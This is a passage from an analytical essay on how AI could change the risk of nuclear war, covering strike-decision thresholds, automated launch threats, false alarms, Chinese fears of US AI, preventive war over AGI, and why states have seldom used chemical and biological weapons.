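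Democracies also use biased software, but the people it harms can complain publicly and sometimes get it changed. In an autocracy, leaders may never learn that the software is biased.

The same could happen to a war plan. Suppose commanders report that 90% of their vehicles work, because the last one to report the true figure of 60% lost his job. A program that combines 10,000 such reports will produce a precise but wrong estimate of 90%. An autocrat could avoid some of this by collecting data directly from engines and satellites, and might then be better informed than his predecessors. He would still depend on people to estimate morale, and on someone brave enough to tell him that the program was wrong. Farrell and colleagues describe the mechanism but don't measure its strength, so it is hard to say whether the benefit of better data would outweigh the harm from false reports.

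### Officers who can refuse

A nuclear order has to pass through people who can delay, question or refuse it, and each of them also has a threshold for striking. If the leader would strike at a 90.9% chance of success but needs a general who would do so only at 99.0%, a 95% chance does not lead to war. If software replaces the general, a 95% chance does lead to war, even though the leader's threshold has not changed.

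If an order needs the cooperation of ten people, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing, it has only a 35% chance of going through, compared with 81% if it needs two people.

Autocrats have an added reason to want fewer people involved in a nuclear launch. Horowitz explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that they often distrust their own armed forces and try to prevent coups by promoting officers for loyalty. Algorithms could reduce the number of people needed for a launch and make rulers less dependent on soldiers who secretly oppose them. Horowitz therefore thinks autocrats may accept more dangerous uses of AI in their nuclear forces. They may hesitate at first because they dislike giving up power, even to a machine. They would also have reason to fear the engineers who maintained such a system.

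Democratic leaders get around objections as well. In 1980 Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, opposed a mission to rescue hostages in Iran, and President Carter held the decisive meetings when he knew Vance could not attend. The mission failed. But Vance did resign in protest, which software in his place would not have done.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

An aggressive leader might also automate nuclear weapons to make threats. A threat to attack another nuclear state is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite the attacker's own destruction. Handing the launch decision to a computer could make the threat more believable, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window to show the other driver that he can no longer swerve.

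In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this on two samples of the British public and on 117 members of parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Putin warns that if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In one version, humans keep control of the launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO's attack. Participants in the first experiment also read that Putin or a computer, depending on the version, would make the final decision. The later two experiments left that sentence out.

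| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 800 people | Public, about 1,060 people | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change, about 39% either way |
| Willingness to defy it | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | No significant change | Support for defying it about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

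Oddly, automation made the MPs less willing to fight even though it didn't make the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the machine, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Each MP saw both versions, which makes a difference easier to detect in a small sample but may also have drawn attention to the comparison.

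A leader could get about 70% of an automated threat's effect on MPs without giving up control of his weapons. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the study, also tested a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit threat under human control moved the MPs 0.39 points towards backing down on a seven-point scale, and an automated threat moved them 0.56 points.

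Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, whereas a real government would have to wonder whether the machine was switched on or even existed. In the first experiment, public support for defying the threat was between 42% and 47% in every version of the scenario.

Even so, the results suggest how AI could encourage a war that begins without nuclear weapons. If Putin expected an automated nuclear threat to keep NATO out, the invasion of Estonia would look more likely to succeed. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) contrasts this use of automation with the Soviet Dead Hand, which was basically defensive. If Russia made an automated threat to support an invasion, a nuclear launch would depend on sensors that could mistake something else for a NATO attack.

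### Why reckless leaders have held back

Aggressive leaders can evidently be deterred. Stalin, Mao and two leaders of North Korea have had nuclear weapons, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945. In 1957 Mao told a meeting in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity and leave the other half alive, but he was cautious once China had the bomb. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons against Iran but did not use them against the coalition in 1991.

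This record is less reassuring than it looks. If nuclear use had a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for the 81 years since 1945 would still be 44%. At 5% a year, that chance would be under 2%, so the record is good evidence against a 5% annual risk but weak evidence against a 1% risk.

The record also comes mostly from a time when a disarming strike looked likely to fail. A leader who thinks the chance of success is 60% will wait whether his threshold for striking is 90.9% or 99.0%, so we can't tell from his restraint which threshold he has. We could tell from his decision only if his estimate fell between the two, and better AI might give him such an estimate.

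American restraint is harder to explain this way. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them in Vietnam, which could not have retaliated in kind. Schwartz and Horowitz discuss a nuclear taboo, under which a state that used the bomb would expect terrible political consequences. A taboo adds to $L$ even when the victim cannot retaliate. It might do little to stop a leader who already ignored world opinion.

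Satisfied states with better AI could also use it to deter aggressors. It could help them protect their command systems, improve their decoys and notice preparations for an attack sooner. But to deter an attack, these measures have to change the attacker's estimate of his chances. In the months before February 2022, the American and British governments detected Putin's preparations and announced them publicly, but he invaded Ukraine anyway, still believing he would win quickly. A visible defence should work best on an expansionist who weighs the evidence soberly, and worst on a leader who expects to die whatever he does.

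Software and weapons can also outlast the government that bought them. A cautious leader might develop the means to disarm a rival with a 95% chance of success, never consider using them, and then lose an election to someone who would strike if the chance of success were above 90.9%.

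## Could fear of another state's AI cause a first strike?

A leader who wants nothing from his rival may still strike first because he expects to be attacked. This fear lowers $S$, the value of waiting in the decision rule. Suppose the leader in the base case thinks there is a 5% chance that his enemy is about to strike, and being struck is worth −1000 to him. Waiting is then worth −50, so his strike threshold falls from 99.0% to 950/1010, or 94.1%.

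| Chance he gives to an enemy attack | Value of waiting | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 99.0% |
| 5% | −50 | 94.1% |
| 20% | −200 | 79.2% |
| 50% | −500 | 49.5% |
| 95% | −950 | 5.0% |

An enemy's AI can cause this fear even if it doesn't work. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn made this point in a 2018 RAND study of AI and nuclear war. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes their argument that a system for tracking and targeting nuclear launchers becomes destabilising as soon as others believe it works. They added that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. One reason may be that the threatened state can still use its weapons while the system is unfinished, but expects a time when it may not be able to.

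However, the states with the most to fear from a disarming strike are usually the weaker ones, which have little hope of disarming a strong state. If a weak state's attack had a 5% chance of disarming its enemy, striking first would make sense only if it were about 95% sure that the enemy was going to attack. Little except a warning system's report of missiles in the air could make a leader that sure.

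A strong state needs much less fear to be tempted to strike first. If its leader thinks his attack has an 80% chance of success, a 20% chance that the weaker side is about to fire is enough to tempt him. The weaker side's precautions can therefore be dangerous even if they never cause an accident, because they add to that fear.

### What a frightened state can do

Building more weapons is the slowest response and the least likely to cause a mistaken launch, because it doesn't force anyone to decide faster. It can still start an arms race, because a rival may think the larger arsenal is meant for a first strike.

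Dispersal works best when it is routine, because a submarine that is always on patrol doesn't alarm other states the way launchers do when they leave their garrisons only in a crisis.

A state can adopt launch on warning faster than it can build a new fleet of submarines, but its leader would then have to decide whether to launch from sensor data alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect states that doubt their second strike to move towards such hair-trigger alert and to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

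Delegating the launch decision could let more people, or a machine, start a war by mistake, but it can also reduce the pressure on the leader to launch quickly. The Soviet Perimeter system is the best example. By most accounts, the leadership had to switch it on in a crisis, and it then checked for both nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with the high command. A leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful alarm, because retaliation would follow even if he died. A system that waits for explosions is also safer than launch on warning in one respect, because a faulty satellite cannot trigger it.

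Horowitz thinks insecure states will take the most dangerous risks with AI, which suggests that they will also delegate the most to it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly think that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they doubt that every nuclear power would keep a promise to leave the decision to humans. The one clear precedent, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, fits this only partly. The Soviet Union had the world's largest nuclear arsenal when it built Perimeter, but it feared for its leaders more than for its missiles, because American missiles in Europe might reach the leaders within about ten minutes. A state with plenty of weapons can therefore feel insecure enough to automate if it thinks an enemy could stop its leaders from ordering a launch.

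### False alarms

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported the warning as a false alarm because he reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the system, which was new. Ground radar also showed no missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

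Soviet aircraft had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might have found the mistake themselves, so nobody can say how close the alarm came to causing a war. He later called his decision roughly a fifty-fifty guess.

AI might well have prevented this alarm. A program could compare views from several satellites, check the angle of the sun and look for the same objects on radar, all within seconds. This would leave the officers more time to think.

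But Petrov also relied on an idea of what an American attack would be meant to achieve, and software might have no such idea. Rendall and colleagues cite Payne's argument that systems built on pattern recognition are poorly suited to tasks that need empathy and an understanding of context. Payne wrote this in 2018, before language models could discuss an enemy's motives at length, so the argument applies better to a program that only classifies sensor data. Petrov's idea could also have been wrong, because an attack meant to kill the Soviet leadership before a larger salvo might have begun with only a few missiles.

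#### A better alarm is easier to believe

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how often the system is wrong and on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in 100,000 on a quiet day and one in 100 on a day of severe crisis, and the system detects 99% of real attacks. The table gives the chance that an alarm is real.

| False alarms | Quiet day | Day of severe crisis |
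|---|---|---|
| One every 10 years | 3.5% | 97% |
| One every 100 years | 27% | 99.7% |

A leader who fires only when he is at least 95% sure would ignore both systems on a quiet day and believe both in a crisis. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer and nothing else changes, the risk of a mistaken war falls tenfold.

The gain from better sensors shrinks if people change their behaviour in response. A state that once planned to absorb an attack before answering might adopt launch on warning because its sensors had become good enough. A false alarm, though rare, could then start a war, which was impossible under the old policy. Officers who had seen ten years of correct reports would also be less inclined to doubt the next one. Experiments have found this automation bias in less serious work.

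False alarms may not stay rare in a crisis, because both sides would be moving forces and jamming radars, and each might be trying to mislead the other's software. An error rate measured over ten quiet years would then be a poor guide to how often false alarms would occur.

A cyberattack can cause another kind of false alarm, in which the damage is real but a government is mistaken about who intended it. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts in a dialogue between the two countries warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. They thought this could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

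### What Chinese researchers fear

On 23 November 2026, *The New York Times* published an investigation by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, who had reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and spoken to experts and former American officials. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that military researchers in China fear AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster.

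Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the time for an American nuclear decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* describes this as a scenario, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the United States has such a system or plans to build one.

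The ninety-second figure also concerns the speed of a decision, which seldom matters in a planned first strike because an attacker who chooses when to strike can deliberate for weeks. Ninety seconds would matter much more if a state were trying to hit a mobile launcher that a satellite had just spotted, or if Washington had to react to a Chinese launch.

Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the newspaper that nobody was handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI would shape all the information used to decide whether to fire. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) notes that the investigation reports fears and forecasts. It does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and it contains no official statement from Beijing.

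Chinese authors also worry about other uses of AI. Two military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false data and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. Others, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, have observed that AI-enabled cyberattacks could help an enemy find weaknesses in systems that support China's nuclear forces. The fear of cyberattacks seems better founded than the fear for the missiles themselves, given what AI can already do with software.

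Published studies may not reflect what leaders think. Researchers at military institutes have reasons to stress foreign threats, including their own budgets, and a hundred papers may repeat the same few sources. But the fear does not seem confined to researchers. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, said that Beijing expects AI to make it much harder for its missiles to survive. In July, Xi Jinping also held a meeting on military uses of AI.

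#### An older fear

China has behaved like a state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear first strike. It had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has an estimated 620 now, and the US Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Since 2020 it has built about 320 missile silos in three silo fields in the desert. The department also says China has begun building a launch-on-warning capability.

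In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) uses Chinese-language sources to argue that Xi's military reforms of 2015–16 set the scale of the new force. Those reforms came years before most of the AI that now worries Chinese researchers, so AI cannot be the main cause of the buildup. In Zhang's account, China sizes its force against whichever country it regards as its main adversary. It built its 1980s force against the Soviet Union and stopped once it judged that it could hit Soviet cities. That force could do almost nothing to the United States, which Beijing came to see as its main adversary after 2011. China then began to worry about American counterforce and missile defence, and AI could make both more effective.

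Some American officials and analysts see the same build-up as a search for parity, a way to coerce China's neighbours, or preparation for a limited nuclear war. These explanations can overlap, because a force that survives an attack can also support coercion. Zhang's account has the advantage of explaining why China stopped building in the 1980s. It also implies that the force's final size will depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce weapons that the United States builds.

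China's new silos increase the number of warheads the United States would need for a first strike. Aiming two at each silo would use 640 of the around 1,800 warheads it deploys, more than a third. But the silos also give China a reason to want launch on warning, the usual protection for silo missiles. China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but a false alarm could lead it to break that promise by responding to an attack its leaders wrongly believed was under way.

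Relying on submarines would be a calmer response, though the range of their missiles limits them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) reports that in July 2026 China fired what was probably a JL-2 missile from a submarine, and that it landed more than 7,200 kilometres away. From waters near China, a missile with that range could reach Alaska, Guam and Hawaii, but not the continental United States. The Pentagon believes that China has already replaced its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3, which would let its submarines threaten more of the United States from closer to China.

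According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the *Times* investigation suggests that fear of American AI could also make China less willing to limit its arsenal. American restraint might not help much, because satellites can't show that a country has worse software the way they can show that it has fewer missiles.

### War to stop a rival's AI

A state may also fear how powerful a rival will become with much better AI, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. If one country might use AGI to dominate all the others, they have a reason to attack it first. They would target data centres, power supplies and perhaps chip factories, probably starting with cyberattacks or conventional missiles. Iran has already bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in March 2026 during its conflict with the United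 States. At least one American analyst has urged the US government to consider striking Chinese data centres if China gets close to AGI first.

Such an attack could become nuclear if the victim retaliated with nuclear weapons, or if the attacker, expecting this, tried to destroy those weapons at the start.

#### The commitment problem

War is wasteful, so two states should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that one reason they sometimes fail is that a state may be unable to commit itself to a promise.

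Suppose two states share something worth 100, and a war would give all of it to the winner but do 10 worth of damage to each side. If they are equally strong, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so any division that gives both more than 40 is better than war. Suppose also that one state's chance of winning will soon drop to 10%. After that, it can expect 10 − 10 = 0 from a war and its rival can expect 80, so the declining state will get at most 20 in any settlement. It does better by fighting now, when it can expect 40. The rising state would be willing to promise it 45 to avoid the war, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise.

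AI could make the shift in power unusually large and fast, and the shift would be hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead, and both might enter a war expecting to win. Fearon's article also covers this route to war, which can arise because states have reasons to bluff about their strength.

If a nuclear war meant a loss of 1,000 for each side, the declining state would expect −950 from fighting today and would do better to accept nothing. Between nuclear states, preventive war therefore makes sense only if the attacker expects to escape nuclear retaliation, or thinks that living under a rival's AI would be about as bad as a nuclear war. Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argued that even a superintelligence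 would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, the state that falls behind in AI keeps its deterrent and has much less reason to attack.

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024), the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt worries more about the period when AI is automating research and military technology is changing very quickly. He describes two dangers. The first is that there may be no peaceful arrangement that every side prefers to war, for instance because second strikes no longer work or because the leading state cannot promise to spare the others. The second is that such an arrangement may exist, but leaders fail to reach it in time because it is complicated and unprecedented. He thinks the second danger is easier to reduce, since it comes partly from misunderstanding.

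#### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace, under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as a counterpart to mutually assured destruction, with rivals using preventive sabotage against any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. The sabotage could start with spying and covert interference in model training, escalate to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and end with missile strikes on data centres.

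The hope is that no state would have to sabotage another's AI project. A state that knew its rivals could wreck its largest project would have less to gain from rushing ahead, and its rivals would have less to fear. Hendrycks and his co-authors also argue that data centres are so vulnerable that something like MAIM already exists.

An important weakness in the analogy is that nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack that everyone can see, while MAIM requires a state to strike before the danger arrives, based on an estimate of what is happening inside a rival's computers. If the estimate is too high, the state attacks a rival that was doing nothing unusual, and if it is too low, the attack comes too late. Even a successful attack might only delay the rival's AI work, so the attacker would have to be ready to strike again, each time against a nuclear power that was angrier and better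 prepared.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to great powers enforcing limits on AI by threatening to attack each other, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), RAND researchers also put resilience first, so that a country could survive a rival's advance without having to prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more open to deterrence. They think carefully designed threats might discourage a race, though they expect a race to make both sabotage and missile strikes more likely.

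#### What a leader would have to believe

A strike on a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme looks rational only if a leader accepts all of the following:

- The rival's AI will soon give it a decisive military advantage that others cannot quickly match.
- The rival would use that advantage to do terrible harm, and no promise or treaty could prevent this.
- His own spies can tell him when the moment is close, but not yet past.
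- An attack would stop the programme or delay it for years, even if copies of the software exist elsewhere.
- Nothing cheaper would work, such as stealing the technology or catching up.
- The rival would not answer with nuclear weapons, or its AI is a danger on the same scale.

If a leader were 80% sure of each of these six beliefs, and they were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be only 26%. In practice the beliefs would not be independent. A leader who is convinced that AGI means world domination will probably also distrust treaties and accept more risk of retaliation.

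There are good reasons to doubt several of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive advantage may require a very long lead, because a slightly weaker AI might be enough to defend against a slightly stronger one. A state that is behind can also steal the leader's models, and a successful theft would be far cheaper than a war. They report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and that it would take the fifth to keep out a top-priority operation by a powerful state.

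Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself rapidly. American leaders accepted some risk of nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and might do so again to avoid a permanent defeat.

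#### How likely is it?

In the most direct work on this question, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They found that a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This reverses the usual picture, in which the state that is behind attacks in desperation. It makes sense under the decision rule, because a state that already had AGI might have a better chance of success and still fear losing its lead.

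In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examine shifts in the balance of power as one of six pathways to war. RAND sums up their conclusion by telling readers not to lose sleep over it. These are judgements about politics, and no past case resembles a race to AGI closely enough to test them.

The danger depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. In the base case, a leader who sees a 1% chance that a rival's AI will cause him a loss of 1000 has a threshold of 98.0%. If he thinks the chance is 60%, his threshold falls to 39.6%. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, describes a dilemma based on the RAND work. Explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could make a preventive attack more likely, but keeping them ignorant is also risky, because a leader who learned the truth suddenly would have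 little time to consider anything except an attack.

This fear could play a part in an ordinary crisis over Taiwan. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would increase the chance of a crisis there turning into war. That war would probably have several causes besides AI and start with conventional weapons. But it would put American and Chinese nuclear forces on alert at the same time, and officers on both sides would then be most likely to believe a false alarm.

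## Why have states seldom used chemical and biological weapons?

Chemical and biological weapons can rarely disarm an enemy, because they hurt people but leave missiles intact. A state that uses them usually has a goal other than disarming its enemy.

A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical intended to kill, injure or incapacitate, or a device for spreading one. Intent is part of the definition because many of these chemicals also have peaceful uses, such as purifying drinking water with chlorine. A biological weapon spreads bacteria, viruses or other organisms that cause disease, or toxins, which are poisons that living things make. It can target people, livestock or crops.

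The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, and many governments reserved the right to use them in retaliation. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does the same for chemical weapons. It also bans tear gas as a method of warfare, although police may use it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects its 193 member states and has overseen the destruction of every stockpile they declared. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, in an essay in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton, 2024), put that convention's budget at $1.5 million a year and its full-time staff at three.

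| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Seconds | Minutes for nerve agents, hours for mustard gas | Usually days |
| Control | Blast is predictable, fallout less so | Depends on the wind | Depends on the weather, and some diseases spread |
| Concealment | Hard, especially if the state tests | Easier, but an army needs tonnes | Easiest, because the work resembles civilian research |
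| Military effect | Destroys troops, weapons and bases | Strong against unprotected troops, much weaker against masks and suits | Too slow and uncertain for most battles |

Biological weapons also differ in how easily an attacker can contain them. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so an attacker can roughly confine it to one area. Smallpox could spread back to the attacker's own cities.

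### Chemical weapons in war

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released chlorine from nearly 6,000 cylinders and opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line. Their commanders had not expected such success and had too few reserves to exploit it. Both sides soon had masks and gas, and gas did not break the stalemate. By 1918 it had caused roughly 1.3 million casualties, but only about 90,000 deaths, around 1% of the war's military dead.

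Most later users attacked enemies who could not retaliate with chemical weapons. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and won quickly, but it also had far better conventional forces. Japan used gas in China between 1937 and 1945, and Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, but neither won its war.

Iraq's war with Iran is the best evidence that chemical weapons can work. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents from 1983 to 1988 against massed, poorly protected infantry, and Iran never built a chemical arsenal large enough to deter it. In April 1988 Iraqi troops retook the Faw peninsula in about two days with the help of nerve agents. Iran accepted a ceasefire that summer, though exhaustion and missile attacks on Tehran also contributed. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft had gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq, and killed up to 5,000 people. Foreign governments did little to punish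 Saddam Hussein.

In Syria, a sarin attack on the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta on 21 August 2013 killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's count. President Assad denied responsibility, but under threat of American air strikes he brought Syria into the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later blamed his forces for further attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and one with chlorine at Douma in 2018. The rebels in Douma agreed to leave about a day after the chlorine attack. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government has cooperated with the OPCW, which restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

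#### Ukraine

Laboratories working for the OPCW have repeatedly found CS, a tear gas, in samples from the front line in Ukraine. In its first report, the OPCW did not try to identify who had used the gas (The Moscow Times, *Chemical weapons watchdog says banned gas found in Ukraine samples*, 2024). The first investigation to connect it to Russian forces came out on 17 November 2026. The investigation, which Ukraine led with OPCW help, found that a Russian drone had dropped a tear gas grenade on Ukrainian troops in September 2024 (Quell, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, 2026). The evidence includes a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel.

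Ukraine's foreign ministry claims a much larger total of 14,189 cases since February 2023, with 3,664 soldiers seeking medical help, according to UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* (2026). That is about one patient for every four cases, which fits how Russian troops reportedly use the gas. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot agent* cites Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use it to drive soldiers out of their trenches so that other weapons can hit them.

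Russia denies using chemical weapons. In TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*, Russia's representative accuses Ukraine of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Britain and the United States accuse Russia of using chloropicrin. The OPCW's laboratory findings concern tear gas, so the public evidence for chloropicrin is weaker.

### Biological weapons programmes

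Japan is the only state known to have used biological weapons on a large scale, and they did not win it the war in China. Its aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese cities, including Ningbo in 1940, where about 100 people died. In 1942 Japanese troops contaminated wells and food in Zhejiang province, and by some accounts thousands of Japan's own soldiers then fell ill. Estimates of how many Chinese people the attacks killed vary enormously, partly because the war was already causing epidemics.

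About two dozen countries have had organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, according to *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon?* (Cross and Carus, 2025). The number with programmes at the same time peaked at ten in the late 1970s. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. In April 2025 the American government judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes and that Iran still intended to research biological agents for offensive use. It also had concerns about China's activities.

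The Soviet programme was an exception, lasting more than six decades and employing tens of thousands of people. It continued in secret after Moscow joined the treaty banning it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

Outsiders still know very little about how the Soviet Union would have used its biological weapons. Cross and Carus report that the evidence is sparse enough to doubt whether a doctrine for battlefield use existed. The programme's size therefore doesn't show that Soviet leaders planned a biological first strike, since they could have meant the weapons for retaliation, for use alongside nuclear weapons, or for sabotage.

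### Why they held back

#### Low military value

Biological weapons have little military value, because a commander can seldom wait several days for the enemy to fall ill, and sunlight or a change of wind can ruin the attack. Cross and Carus think this low value explains the rarity of biological weapons better than any taboo does. States readily sign treaties giving up weapons they consider useless, especially if signing brings diplomatic credit. Cross and Carus add that the norm against these weapons has come under more pressure, yet the number of known programmes has not risen.

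That last argument is weaker than it looks, because intelligence agencies find these programmes hard to detect. Cross and Carus themselves recount that Western governments seem to have had no idea how large Japan's programme was, and that the United States grossly underestimated the Soviet one.

Low military value is also a poor explanation for why states have seldom used chemical weapons, since Iraq found them useful enough to keep using them for five years. They are much less useful against troops with masks and protective suits, although the suits slow those troops down.

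#### Harm to one's own side

At Loos in September 1915, some of the chlorine that British troops released drifted back into their own trenches. A contagious disease could do the attacker far more damage. In Paxton's collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that germs engineered to cause a pandemic would be too hard to control to be useful for either attack or deterrence. The risk of blowback should discourage any leader who cares about his own population, unless he believes he can protect it. That risk is much less of an obstacle to using anthrax or nerve gas far from home.

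#### Fear of retaliation

Germany produced about 12,000 tonnes of the nerve agent tabun during the Second World War but did not use it in battle. In 1942 Churchill threatened large-scale gas attacks on Germany if Hitler used gas against the Soviet Union. German experts also told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents of their own. The Allies had none, so this mistaken belief may have helped to prevent Germany from using tabun. Germany also had reason for caution because its army relied heavily on horses, which were hard to protect from gas.

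Fear of retaliation in kind fits well with states' choice of victims, but it cannot explain why Germany, Britain and France kept using gas after 1915, when each side could expect the other to retaliate. By then restraint had already broken down, and a side that stopped alone would have given its enemy an advantage.

#### Moral norms

Disgust at poison and disease probably contributed too, but it is hard to measure. Hitler banned biological weapons and kept the ban even as Germany was losing, although parts of the SS defied him. Morality is unlikely to explain the ban, given that his government was murdering millions of people, many of them with gas.

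States' secrecy about these weapons is better evidence that norms matter. Only the United States and Egypt have publicly acknowledged a biological weapons programme while it was running, and states accused of using chemical weapons nearly always deny it, evidently because they expect political damage. UA.News reports that in November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's executive council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. But that penalty has not persuaded Russia to admit to any use of chemical weapons or, according to Ukraine, to stop using them.

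#### Organisational failure

Some states may have held back because their weapons did not work. In another essay in Paxton's collection, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that Iraq made large quantities of liquid anthrax and botulinum toxin, but nobody there knew how to dry them, which is essential for spreading them well. Iraq put the liquid in bombs designed for chemicals, which would have destroyed most of it when they exploded. The American programme ran for 27 years and cost about $700 million, and its scientists needed about 20 of those years to learn to handle the agents. Their botulinum toxin lost its toxicity when they turned it into a spray.

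Even experts struggled to reproduce work that other experts had already done. The Soviet laboratory Vector took five years to develop a production process for an existing smallpox weapon, even with help from the scientists who had designed it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames many of the failures of such programmes on secrecy, which keeps teams apart, so that people who find a problem cannot easily discuss it with those who could solve it.

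Low value and technical failure together probably best explain why states have seldom used biological weapons. The two overlap, since a weapon that nobody can make reliable has little value. For chemical weapons, the record points more towards fear of retaliation and enemies' protection against attack. Attackers spared strong enemies but not weak ones, which suggests that moral norms were not decisive.

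### What would count as success?

In a nuclear first strike, success means preventing retaliation. A chemical attack can succeed on the battlefield and still bring retaliation, because the victim's aircraft and missiles survive. The decision rule therefore needs a separate chance of retaliation, $r$. If an attack that merely fails costs nothing in itself, the leader attacks when

$$pW - rL > S.$$

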